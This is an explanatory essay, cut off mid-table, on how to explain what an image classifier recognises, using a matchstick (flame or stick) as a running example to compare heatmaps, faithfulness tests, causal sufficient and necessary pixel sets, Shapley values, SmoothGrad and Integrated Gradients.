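# Explaining what an image classifier recognises, such as the flame or the stick of a matchstick

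## What an image classifier computes and what the matchstick question asks

An image classifier is a trained program that scores an image against each class on a fixed list, such as "candle", "otter" or "matchstick", and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Almost all classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI ID a Cat?* (2025) explains that the network learns from millions of examples; no programmer writes down what a cat looks like. The trained network is accurate but hard to interpret, because it gives a label without a reason. When it labels a photograph of a burning match "matchstick", the label may come from the flame, the wooden stick, both together, or something else in the frame, such as the dark background.

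The answer matters when the classifier is used on photographs unlike those it was trained on. A network that relies on flames may fail on a box of unused matches. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites a more serious case from medicine. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it did badly on X-rays from other hospitals.

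Much of the research on explaining classifiers uses ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled photographs, particularly a subset with 1,000 classes. The organisers of the yearly contest based on this subset chose the classes so that none contains another, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Matchstick is class 644. The class list in Salient ImageNet, a public catalogue of the visual patterns that matter for each class, also includes candle (470), lighter (626), torch (862) and metal nail (677). So a flame fits at least four classes, and a thin straight object fits a nail as well as a match.

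### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, a red, green and blue value for each pixel. In a convolutional network, the older of the two main designs, each layer slides a set of small filters across the grid it receives. Each filter has learned to detect a local pattern and produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the pattern is present and low where it is absent. Filters in the first layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers take the earlier feature maps as input, so their filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, perhaps fur, a wheel or a flame.

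ResNet-50, a convolutional network that appears in many of the experiments on this subject, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells each. It averages each map into a single number, and then computes the score of every class as a weighted sum of those averages:

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{c,j}\, r_j(x) + b_c$$

Here $x$ is the image, $r_j(x)$ is the average of feature map $j$, $w_{c,j}$ is the learned weight that connects detector $j$ to class $c$, $b_c$ is a constant, and $S_c$ is the class score, or logit. This last step of the network is quite transparent, since multiplying $w_{c,j}$ by $r_j(x)$ gives the amount detector $j$ added to the matchstick score. The product doesn't show what detector $j$ responds to.

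A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Raising the score of one class therefore lowers the probability of the others. In an invented example, matchstick scores 9, candle 7 and lighter 6, and the other classes score low enough to ignore. The probability of matchstick is then 84%. If someone covers the stick and the candle score rises to 9 while the matchstick score stays the same, the probability of matchstick drops to 49%, although the evidence for a match has not changed. For this reason, many explanation methods use the class score instead of the probability.

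The newer design, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches, often 16 or 32 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer can then update each patch's numbers using information from all the other patches, whereas a single convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

Another quantity that comes up constantly in this field is the gradient of a class score, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel value changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. It is written $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$ for pixel value $i$. If raising one red value at the tip of the match by 0.01 raises the matchstick score by 0.02 (invented figures again), the gradient there is 2. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, explains that close to the given photograph, the score behaves approximately like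 a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient supplying the weights. The approximation holds for small changes, but removing the flame is a large change, and the gradient can be a poor guide to how that would affect the score.

### Why training leaves the question open

During training, the network produces probabilities for a photograph, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the correct class becomes more probable. The only guidance is the label, which applies to the whole photograph. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes how the people who checked ImageNet's labels only had to confirm that the named object was somewhere in the image. Nobody marked the stick or recorded whether the match was lit.

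Suppose a toy network has just two detectors, one for flames ($f$) and one for sticks ($s$), each giving 1 when its pattern is present and 0 when it is absent, and the matchstick score is $af + bs$. If every matchstick in the training photographs is burning, they all score $a + b$, so the weights $a=4, b=0$ do exactly as well on them as $a=0, b=4$ or $a=2, b=2$. The three networks give different scores to an unlit match (0, 4 and 2 respectively), but training never included one.

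Real photographs are less uniform, and the other classes help determine how much weight the network gives to the flame and the stick. A network that gave all its weight to the flame would also give candles and torches a high matchstick score, and training would correct this. But training can do so without changing the flame's weight in the matchstick score, by raising the candle score whenever wax is visible.

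Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, describe the same situation with otters. If many training photographs of otters contain water, a classifier may learn to associate water with the class and do worse on otters on land. They argue that collecting more photographs of the same kind would not help, because water would appear with the otters just as often. For sticking plasters, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, list fingers as a cue for ImageNet's "band aid" class. Accuracy falls by 41.54% when noise disturbs the part of the image where the fingers are.

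Both papers call such cues spurious, meaning that they tend to appear with the object but are not part of it. What a classifier relies on is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on the separate dispute over whether the terms "spurious" and "shortcut" apply to a flame.

Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of the spurious cues in their catalogue were also an essential part of some other class. Such a cue can lower accuracy on the class it appears with. Accuracy on "car wheel" photographs that show a lot of the car was 54.2% lower, on average across the models tested, than on those that show little of it, apparently because the bodywork is stronger evidence for one of the car classes. A large flame in a photograph of a match could in principle shift the label towards candle or torch in the same way.

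### Where the evidence lies and what the network detects there

Explanations usually start with a heatmap. An attribution method gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to a class score, and the heatmap shows those numbers as colours over the photograph. If the burning tip is red in the heatmap and the rest of the match is blue, the evidence for the class seems to be at the tip.

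The parts of an image that are highlighted can depend on the explanation method. *Saliency Maps* reports a test on a photograph that a network had correctly labelled "soup bowl". One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. On a photograph of a dog beside a book, labelled "greyhound", the second method highlighted only the book. Molnar comments that nobody could tell which map was right, because nobody knew what the network had used.

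Even if the heatmap is right and the tip of the match did produce the score, it doesn't show which property of the tip the classifier detected. The tip is on fire, but it is also orange, the brightest spot in the picture, and sharply edged against a dark background. A detector for any one of these properties would highlight the same place. Identifying the right one requires naming a concept, a visual property that people can recognise across images. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) therefore separates sensitivity analysis, which traces which parts of the input affect the output, from neuron interpretation, which looks for the meaning of the units inside the network.

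Concepts are harder to identify than regions, as the records of Salient ImageNet show. Salient ImageNet used a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, and selected the five detectors that contributed most to each class. Adversarial training uses images altered to mislead the network, and tends to make its detectors easier for people to interpret. For each detector, paid annotators looked at the five photographs that activated it most strongly, along with heatmaps and copies altered to exaggerate whatever the detector responds to. They then decided whether it responded to the main object, a separate object or the background.

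Detector 1986 is among the top five for both matchstick and lighter. Salient ImageNet records answers from five annotators for the lighter photographs, and four of them wrote that the detector focused on the flame. The five split three to two on whether the focus was a separate object or part of the lighter, which is a disagreement more about lighters than about the detector. For *feature 1009*, again on lighters, the annotators disagreed about the focus itself. After looking at the same pictures, three chose the flame and two the background. Moayeri and colleagues describe one of the cues they found as "flame in the dark". This kind of name may be more accurate, since the flame and the darkness around it nearly always appear together.

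Experiments can separate some of the candidates. In an appendix, Moayeri and colleagues alter one property of a region and try to preserve the rest. Turning it grey removes the colour, blurring removes fine texture, and cutting it into patches and rotating them at random breaks up the shape. The grey version showed that colour mattered for the body of a European green lizard. Shape mattered for books on a bookcase, where the network answered "tobacco shop" after the patches were rotated. For a match, the grey version would test whether orange matters, but it would keep the brightness of the flame and the dark background.

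### One photograph or the whole class

Most heatmaps explain one label on one photograph. Bau lists this as one drawback of covering parts of an image to see how the score changes, because the result for one image doesn't generalise to others. Someone who asks what a classifier recognises in matchsticks usually wants to know about the whole class.

The two answers can differ. For example, Singla and colleagues show a photograph in which most of the match lies outside the frame. The detectors for the object were much less active than in the average correctly labelled matchstick photograph, and the spurious detector was much more active, but the network still gave the right label. They conclude that the flame compensated for the missing stick. That seems a fair reading of this photograph, but it doesn't show how much the flame counts when the whole stick is in view.

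For the matchstick class, they took the 65 matchstick photographs that activated detector 1986 most strongly and added random noise to the region where the detector was active. They then compared the accuracy of four other classifiers on these photographs before and after adding the noise. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Classifier | Design | Correct before noise | Correct after noise |
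|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 63 of 65 (97%) | 35 of 65 (54%) |
| EfficientNet-B7 | convolutional | 64 of 65 (98%) | 54 of 65 (83%) |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | transformer | 36 of 65 (55%) | 7 of 65 (11%) |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer | 62 of 65 (95%) | 59 of 65 (91%) |

For ResNet-50 and for CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web, this is good evidence that something in the region matters a lot, but it doesn't establish that the flame is what matters. The region comes from a 7 by 7 grid stretched to the size of the photograph, so its edges are vague, and on a burning match it could easily include the head and part of the stick.

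The small loss for ViT-B/32 is harder to interpret. The model may hardly use the region, or it may tolerate noise well. Singla and colleagues warn that a noise-tolerant model loses little wherever the noise falls. The 65 photographs are also a selected sample, the roughly 5% of the class to which the detector responded most. If the detector does respond to flames, they contain few unlit matches.

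The noise test also doesn't show whether a flame without a match would be sufficient for the label, as opposed to necessary. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) tested sufficiency for other classes by searching the web for photographs that show only the cue. They found photographs of bird feeders without hummingbirds that four ImageNet classifiers labelled "hummingbird". The equivalent test for matches would use photographs of flames in which nothing burning looks like a match.

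Moayeri and colleagues measure how much a classifier relies on spurious cues across a class without altering any image. They sort the class's validation photographs by how strongly the spurious detectors respond, then compare accuracy on the top ten and the bottom ten. Across 357 classes, all 89 models they tested did worse when the cues were absent, by 10 to 30%. The models lost accuracy on mostly the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias comes mostly from the shared training photographs and much less from the design of the network.

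If so, a finding about flames in one ImageNet classifier is a reasonable first guess about another. It is only a guess, because the same noise stopped ResNet-50 from recognising 28 matchsticks and ViT-B/32 from recognising three.

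## Fixing what would count as a correct explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their paper is about language systems, but the distinction applies equally to image classifiers. Suppose a heatmap of a burning match highlights the whole match, both flame and stick, but not the background. Most people would find it plausible because it marks what they would point to themselves. But if the network computed the matchstick score from the flame alone, the heatmap is wrong because it is not faithful.

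Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. A program trained on human-written explanations will generate convincing reasons for another model's decisions, but nothing ensures that those reasons match what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

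*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heatmap as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Nobody can check this by eye because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and not need an explanation. They also reject the idea that an explanation must be faithful if it helps people perform better. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

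*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports a user study in which participants rated heatmaps from a network with ordinary training, a network with adversarial training, and an adversarially trained network that also smooths its feature maps. Average trust was 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively, and 58% of participants found the smoothed version the most comprehensible. One comment in its favour was that it "better matches the object". Participants could only compare the heatmaps with the photograph, so their ratings are evidence only about plausibility. A noisy heatmap may be accurate if the network uses scattered pixels.

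Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong for some inputs. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

### Why an outline of the match is not the answer

Instead of asking for opinions, researchers can have someone trace the match in the photograph, then measure how much of the heatmap's heat falls inside the outline. In the pointing game, a common version of this test, a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest pixel lies inside the outline.

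*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that an outline records where the object is, whereas the evidence a model relies on is internal to the model and may lie elsewhere. Scoring a heatmap against the outline assumes that the model uses the object and ignores its surroundings, as *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) notes. If a network recognised matches by the dark background, a correct heatmap would mark the background and score zero. Even if the network does use the match, the outline encloses both the flame and the stick, so the score can't distinguish between them. Separate outlines wouldn't help, because someone would still have to know which part the network uses.

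Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested the difference on brain scans. They trained networks to tell three types of tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. Some networks had an additional training objective that rewarded heatmaps for moving with the image when it was cropped or flipped. With this objective, the hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases instead of 27%, and the share of heat inside the outline rose from 11% to 18%. On three tests of faithfulness, which remove or restore regions in order of their heat and record the effect on the probability, one score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same.

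Their results for pituitary tumours are harder to interpret. Accuracy was above 94%, but the hottest pixel landed on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Either the heatmaps were wrong or the networks were using something other than the tumour, and comparing the heatmaps with the tumour outlines can't show which. The networks may well have been using something else, since earlier work had shown that the choice of slice and the surrounding anatomy reveal the tumour type in this dataset.

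Networks can also use pixels that no annotator would outline. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) took small photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, and removed pixels step by step until only 5% were left. They kept the pixels that mattered most to the network's confidence (the probability it gives to its label). The remaining dots look like nonsense to a person, but the networks classified them about as accurately as the full photographs, and with slightly more confidence on average. In ImageNet photographs, the pixels that were enough for a confident label often lay along the border.

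These results show that the dots are enough for the label, but not that the network depends on them when the rest of the photograph is visible, because the search chose them for their effect on a mostly empty image. The dots were also specific to the network. One network classified its own dots with 94.8% accuracy, while three others, including a second copy of the same design, reached only 26 to 29% on them. So the correct explanation can differ between two networks that give the same label to the same photograph, and a single outline could not then be right for both.

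### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

The alternative is to define a correct explanation by what the network does when parts of the image are missing. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) does this with the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event causes another. The pixels are the possible causes and the label is the effect.

An invented model that detects only flames and sticks makes the definitions easier to follow. A flame adds 4 to the matchstick score, 5 to the candle score and nothing to the nail score. A stick adds 3 to the matchstick score, nothing to the candle score and 4 to the nail score. A class named "other" always scores 1.

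| Visible parts (invented model) | Matchstick | Candle | Nail | Other | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame and stick | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | matchstick |
| Flame only | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | candle |
| Stick only | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | nail |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | other |

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define explanations for a single image. Let $P$ be the set of all pixels in image $x$, and $N(x)$ the label the network gives it. For any set of pixels $A$, let $x_A$ be the image with $A$ visible and everything else masked with a fixed fill, so $x_{P \setminus A}$ is the image with only $A$ masked. In each row below, $A$ must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it meets that row's condition.

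| Kind of set | Condition on $A$ | In the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | $N(x_A) = N(x)$: showing only $A$ keeps the label | flame and stick together |
| Necessary | $N(x_{P \setminus A}) \neq N(x)$: masking $A$ changes the label | the flame; also the stick |
| Complete | both of the above | flame and stick together |
| Contrastive | some change to the pixels in $A$, with all others left alone, changes the label | the flame; also the stick |

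So in the invented model both parts are necessary and neither is sufficient. The necessary and contrastive sets are the same here because the example allows no change except removing a part. They can differ in a real photograph, because the pixels in a contrastive set can take any new values, such as ones that turn the flame green, while those in a necessary set can only be replaced with the fill.

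Real photographs often have several sufficient sets. Chockler and Halpern describe a cat that could be labelled from its ears and nose, its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, found two sufficient sets for a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. The rear tyre was enough for the label by itself, but the front tyre was enough only with a small piece of the rear one. The sufficient sets their search program found covered 3 to 5% of the image on average.

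When several sets are each sufficient, none of them has to be necessary. If someone covers the cat's ears, the tail is still enough to recognise it. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election in which a candidate needs one vote and gets two, from voters A and C. They argue that A's vote explains the win, although the candidate would have won without it. Their definition requires only that A's vote belong to a group of votes (A's and C's) whose joint removal would have changed the result. They criticise an earlier definition that would accept only the votes of all three possible voters together as an explanation, and for the cat only all the body parts together.

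Their definition also depends on which other images the explanation has to hold for. This matters particularly when a label means that something is absent. Most brain scans show no tumour, so almost any healthy-looking pixel goes with the label "no tumour" and could pass as an explanation of it. Chockler and Halpern suggest restricting the comparison to scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, or to the most suspicious regions of the brain.

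### Adding pixels can change the label

It seems natural that if a small part of a photograph is enough for a label, any larger part containing it is enough too. A classifier that always does this is monotonic. In symbols, if $N(x_A) = N(x)$ and $B$ contains $A$, then $N(x_B) = N(x)$.

A photograph of a ladybug shows that image classifiers are not monotonic. ResNet-50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and Kelly and Chockler found a small set of its pixels that is sufficient for that label. When they uncovered a few more pixels (10 according to the figure caption, 20 according to the text), the label changed to "eft", a young newt.

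This can happen even if every pixel only adds evidence, because the label is whichever class has the highest score. Suppose the invented photograph also contains a pale blob that adds 3 to the candle score and a wooden surface that adds 2 to matchstick. With only the flame and the stick visible, matchstick leads candle by 7 to 5. Uncovering the blob puts candle ahead by 8 to 7, and then uncovering the wood as well puts matchstick back ahead by 9 to 8. Real networks may be more erratic than this, since a partly masked photograph is unlike anything they were trained on.

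Kelly and Chockler prove that in a monotonic classifier every sufficient set shares pixels with every necessary set. Without monotonicity, a sufficient set and a necessary set can have no pixels in common, so one person could correctly report that the flame is sufficient and another that the stick is necessary.

A stricter definition avoids the ladybug problem by requiring that $A$ keep the label whatever else is visible, so that $N(x_{A \cup W}) = N(x)$ for every set of pixels $W$. An abductive explanation, a term from logic-based research on classifiers, is stricter still, because the label must stay the same whatever values the other pixels take. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, state that each abductive explanation is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and that the same holds with the two kinds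 swapped. In the invented model, the flame and the stick are each contrastive, so an abductive explanation must contain both. Finding exact explanations of any of these kinds takes too much computation on real images, so programs look for approximate ones.

None of the definitions so far considers confidence, so a sufficient set may keep the label with very low confidence. For a photograph that ResNet-50 labels "washbasin" with confidence 0.6, Kelly and Chockler found a tiny sufficient set with confidence 0.04. They therefore add a threshold $\delta$ and require the set's confidence to be at least $\delta$ times that of the whole photograph. With this requirement, the complete set for the washbasin had a confidence of about 0.76, higher than that of the whole photograph, and masking the set changed the label to "toilet seat".

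They then looked for a set of pixels that would give exactly the original confidence of 0.6, and it took 82% of the image. The pixels they had to add lower the confidence, even though the network labels them "washbasin" when given those pixels alone. Confidence, like the label, can therefore get worse as more of the object appears.

The washbasin is a fairly extreme case. On average, across three networks and three collections of photographs, about 4% of the image was enough to keep the label and about 53% was enough to reproduce the confidence. The answer to how much of a photograph the network uses therefore depends heavily on whether the label or its exact probability needs explaining.

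### Dividing the score into shares

The tests above give yes-or-no answers, while a heatmap assigns each part a number. The best-known rule for calculating such numbers is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. The parts of the image take the place of the players. A characteristic function $v(S)$ gives the winnings when only the parts in $S$ take part, for example the matchstick score when only those parts are visible. With $F$ as the set of all parts, the share of part $i$ is

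$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula gives the average rise in $v$ when part $i$ is uncovered, taken over every order in which the parts can be uncovered one at a time. In the invented model there are only two orders. Uncovering the flame raises the matchstick score from 0 to 4 if it comes first and from 3 to 7 if it comes second, so the flame's share is 4. The stick's share is 3 by the same reasoning. By this measure the flame matters more, although the label needs both parts.

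The calculation grows quickly with the number of parts. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) treats each of an image's 196 patches as a player, which makes about $10^{59}$ possible sets of visible patches, so programs have to estimate the shares.

The result also depends on the choice of $v$. If $v$ is the probability of matchstick instead of the score, the flame's share is 33.8 percentage points and the stick's is 33.0. If $v$ is 1 when the label is matchstick and 0 otherwise, each part gets one half, because the model outputs that label only when both parts are visible. All three calculations apply the formula correctly to the same invented model.

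*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) raises a more serious objection, arguing that Shapley values can give zero to a feature that matters and a non-zero share to one that doesn't. This happens with the characteristic function that explanation software usually uses, where $v(S)$ is the model's average output over all inputs that have the same values as the given input for the features in $S$.

A small invented example shows how. A model has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. Its output is 1 whenever A is present. When A is absent, the output is 0 if B is present and 4 if B is absent. For an input with both present, A alone determines the output, and B makes no difference. The average output over all four possible inputs is 1.5. Learning that A is present moves this average from 1.5 to 1. If B is already known to be present, learning about A moves it from 0.5 to 1. A's share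 is the average of these two changes, −0.5 and +0.5, which is zero. B's share is −0.5, because learning about B first moves the average from 1.5 to 0.5, learning about it second changes nothing, and the average of −1 and 0 is −0.5.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* concludes that Shapley values are the wrong basis for explanations. Létoffé and colleagues blame only the characteristic function and keep the formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025) agrees and recommends a characteristic function that gives credit to features that are critical for changing the decision. Blaming the characteristic function seems the better diagnosis, since the trouble in the small case comes from averaging in the output of 4, which belongs to inputs where A is absent. The function that gave the flame and the stick one half each credits critical parts in the same way. A heatmap based on it would address much the same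 question as a sufficient set, but would show less about how far ahead the matchstick score was.

### Flame or stick, compared with what?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the further difficulty that the Shapley value averages over many comparisons, while people who ask for an explanation usually have a particular comparison in mind. For example, someone who asks why a photograph was labelled "matchstick" may want to know why it wasn't labelled "candle".

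To answer that, one can subtract each part's contribution to the candle score from its contribution to the matchstick score.

| Question about the invented model | Flame | Stick |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the matchstick score 7? | +4 | +3 |
| Why matchstick and not candle? | 4 − 5 = −1 | 3 − 0 = +3 |
| Why matchstick and not nail? | 4 − 0 = +4 | 3 − 4 = −1 |

In the comparison between matchstick and candle, the stick favours matchstick and outweighs the flame, which slightly favours candle. The flame outweighs the stick when the alternative is nail, because the flame then favours matchstick and the stick favours nail. Under the softmax formula, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scores. The stick therefore multiplies the odds of matchstick against candle by $e^3$, about 20, while the flame divides them by about 2.7.

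In *SCOUT*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) developed heatmaps for questions of this kind. In their example, the wheels, bonnet and lights might explain why a vehicle is a truck, but the flatbed explains why it isn't a car. They note that when an object fills the photograph, an ordinary heatmap often covers the whole object, so it is little use for telling similar classes apart. Their method multiplies three heatmaps together: one for the predicted class, an inverted one for the rival class, and one for the network's confidence. A region stays bright only if it is evidence for the prediction, is not evidence for the rival, and is easy for the network to classify. For the invented match, with candle as the rival, the first two maps would dim the flame and keep the stick.

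The question "flame or stick?" therefore has several true answers until someone specifies the contrast and the test. If the test is whether the label survives masking, the answer is both. If it is the share of the matchstick score, the answer is the flame, by 4 to 3. The stick distinguishes the match from a candle, and the flame distinguishes it from a nail. Two heatmap methods that give different results for a photograph of a match may both be faithful if they use different tests or contrasts.

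### Whether an explanation must also suit its user

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that research on heatmaps has focused too much on the model and too little on the person asking. They sort questions by whether they concern one class by itself ("Why husky?") or a contrast ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"), and by whether they concern a narrow class such as husky or a broad group such as dogs. A heatmap that highlights the fur may answer the shih-tzu question well but explain poorly why the animal is a dog and not a cat. A viewer who doesn't know the question can easily misread the map.

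*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also gives weight to the user, and traces failures of explanation to how well people understand the model's reasoning. But it rejects plausibility as a goal and considers pursuing it an ethical problem, because a convincing explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

Taking the user's purpose into account doesn't have to mean judging explanations by their plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. Elisha and colleagues let the user choose the question but still test their heatmaps on the network, by blacking out the most highlighted pixels in steps of 10% and recording how the probabilities change. For a contrast between two classes, they measure how much the rival's probability rises relative to that of the predicted class. For a contrast with a whole group, such as sports cars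 against other cars, they combine the fall in the predicted class's probability with the average rise in the rest of the group.

Their experimental results are less convincing than their argument. They report that heatmaps do better on questions about groups than on distinctions within a group, but they score the two kinds of question with different formulas, which may account for part of the gap. Three of the four researchers had helped develop Iterated Integrated Attributions, the method that scored best on their new tests. It came only third on an older test of contrastive heatmaps, which they take as a sign that the older test is flawed. That may be so, but showing which test is right requires models whose real cues are known in advance.

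The advice to settle the question first is still sound. Someone who wants to sort unlit matches from nails needs to know why the model chooses "match" rather than "nail". The answer should worry them, because only the flame keeps the invented model from labelling a match as a nail, so it would mislabel an unlit one.

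## Making a heatmap from the model's gradients and feature maps

A heatmap assigns a number to each pixel or region of an image. One family of methods computes these numbers from the gradient of a class score, the network's feature maps, or both. These methods are fast and leave the network unchanged, but they need access to its weights, and they don't all measure the same thing.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

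The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of one class score for every pixel value, which a program finds by working backwards through the layers:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

A steep gradient doesn't mean that the pixel contributed a lot to the score, and the sign is easy to misread. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain that a white ball on a dark background has positive gradients, because brightening it raises the ball score, while a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones, even though both are evidence for a ball. The researchers found that ignoring the sign gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs. They also cap the highest 1% of values, because a few pixels have such steep gradients that the rest of the map could otherwise look black.

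Gradient maps tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image, though the network may really rely on scattered pixels. They altered a photograph gradually, by amounts too small for a person to see. The network labelled every version correctly, but the gradients for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed sharply.

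Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient map, and averages the maps from many noisy copies:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 noisy copies of the photograph. The heatmap shows the average sensitivity of the score to each pixel across those copies.

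The evidence for SmoothGrad is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 photographs and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than plain gradients, but this assesses only plausibility. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) used a test closer to faithfulness, revealing pixels in order of heat and recording how quickly the network's confidence rose. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on each of six networks. The test is a little unfair to SmoothGrad, because it favours maps of contribution and SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, but a coherent map can still be a poor guide to which pixels produce the label.

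### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Gradients have a more basic problem, called saturation, that smoothing doesn't fix. Suppose a network computes the matchstick score as $f = \min(\text{flame} + \text{stick},\, 1)$, where each part counts as 1 when it is fully visible and 0 when it is missing. With both visible, the sum is 2 and the score is 1. Dimming the flame slightly might lower the sum to 1.9, but the score stays at 1, and the same is true for the stick. Both gradients are therefore 0 and the heatmap is blank, although the score comes entirely from the flame and the stick. SmoothGrad would hardly help, because even 20% noise would bring the sum below 1 in only about 2 of every 10,000 noisy copies.

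In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show a similar effect in Inception V4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. As they faded a photograph in from black, the output for the correct class rose early and then barely changed. The gradient at the fully visible photograph therefore reveals little about how the output reached that level.

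Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for "nothing there", and fades in the photograph $x$ in small equal steps. At each step the program computes the gradient. It then averages the gradients for each pixel value and multiplies the average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

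$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the invented network, the baseline is (0, 0), where neither part is visible. When a proportion $\alpha$ of each part is visible, the score is $\min(2\alpha, 1)$. Both gradients are 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5. Multiplying each average by the change from 0 to 1 gives 0.5 for both the flame and the stick.

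The attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Each attribution is therefore a share of the rise in the score, so someone can total the attributions for the flame's pixels and compare that with the total for the stick's. Completeness also helps check the calculation, because using too few steps leaves a gap between the sum and the actual rise. Sundararajan and colleagues found 50 steps more than enough to come within 5%, while Sturmfels and colleagues used 500.

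The path from baseline to photograph matters too. If the program brought in the whole flame before any of the stick, the invented score would reach 1 before the stick appeared, and the flame would get all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight fade is the only path that always gives equal credit to inputs with interchangeable roles. It corresponds to a version of the Shapley value for continuous quantities. In this example, the ordinary Shapley value also gives the flame and the stick half the credit each.

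Equal shares don't show how the parts work together, however. If the invented score were flame × stick, each part would again get 0.5, but removing either part would bring the score down to 0. With $\min(\text{flame} + \text{stick},\, 1)$, removing one part leaves it at 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same shares for a network that needs both parts and one that accepts either, so telling them apart requires masking.

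### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline for photographs, because the network's output for it is close to zero. But a black pixel in the photograph then equals its baseline value, so the formula multiplies its average gradient by zero. A network could base its whole matchstick score on the black head of a burnt match, and the heatmap would still give the head no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues compare this to a medical model that uses zero as the baseline for blood sugar. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal to a patient, but it would get no attribution.

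The baseline can also change which part looks more important. Suppose another invented network multiplies each part's brightness by 2 and adds the results. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the flame has brightness 0.9 and the stick 0.3.

| Baseline (invented network) | Flame | Stick |
|---|---|---|
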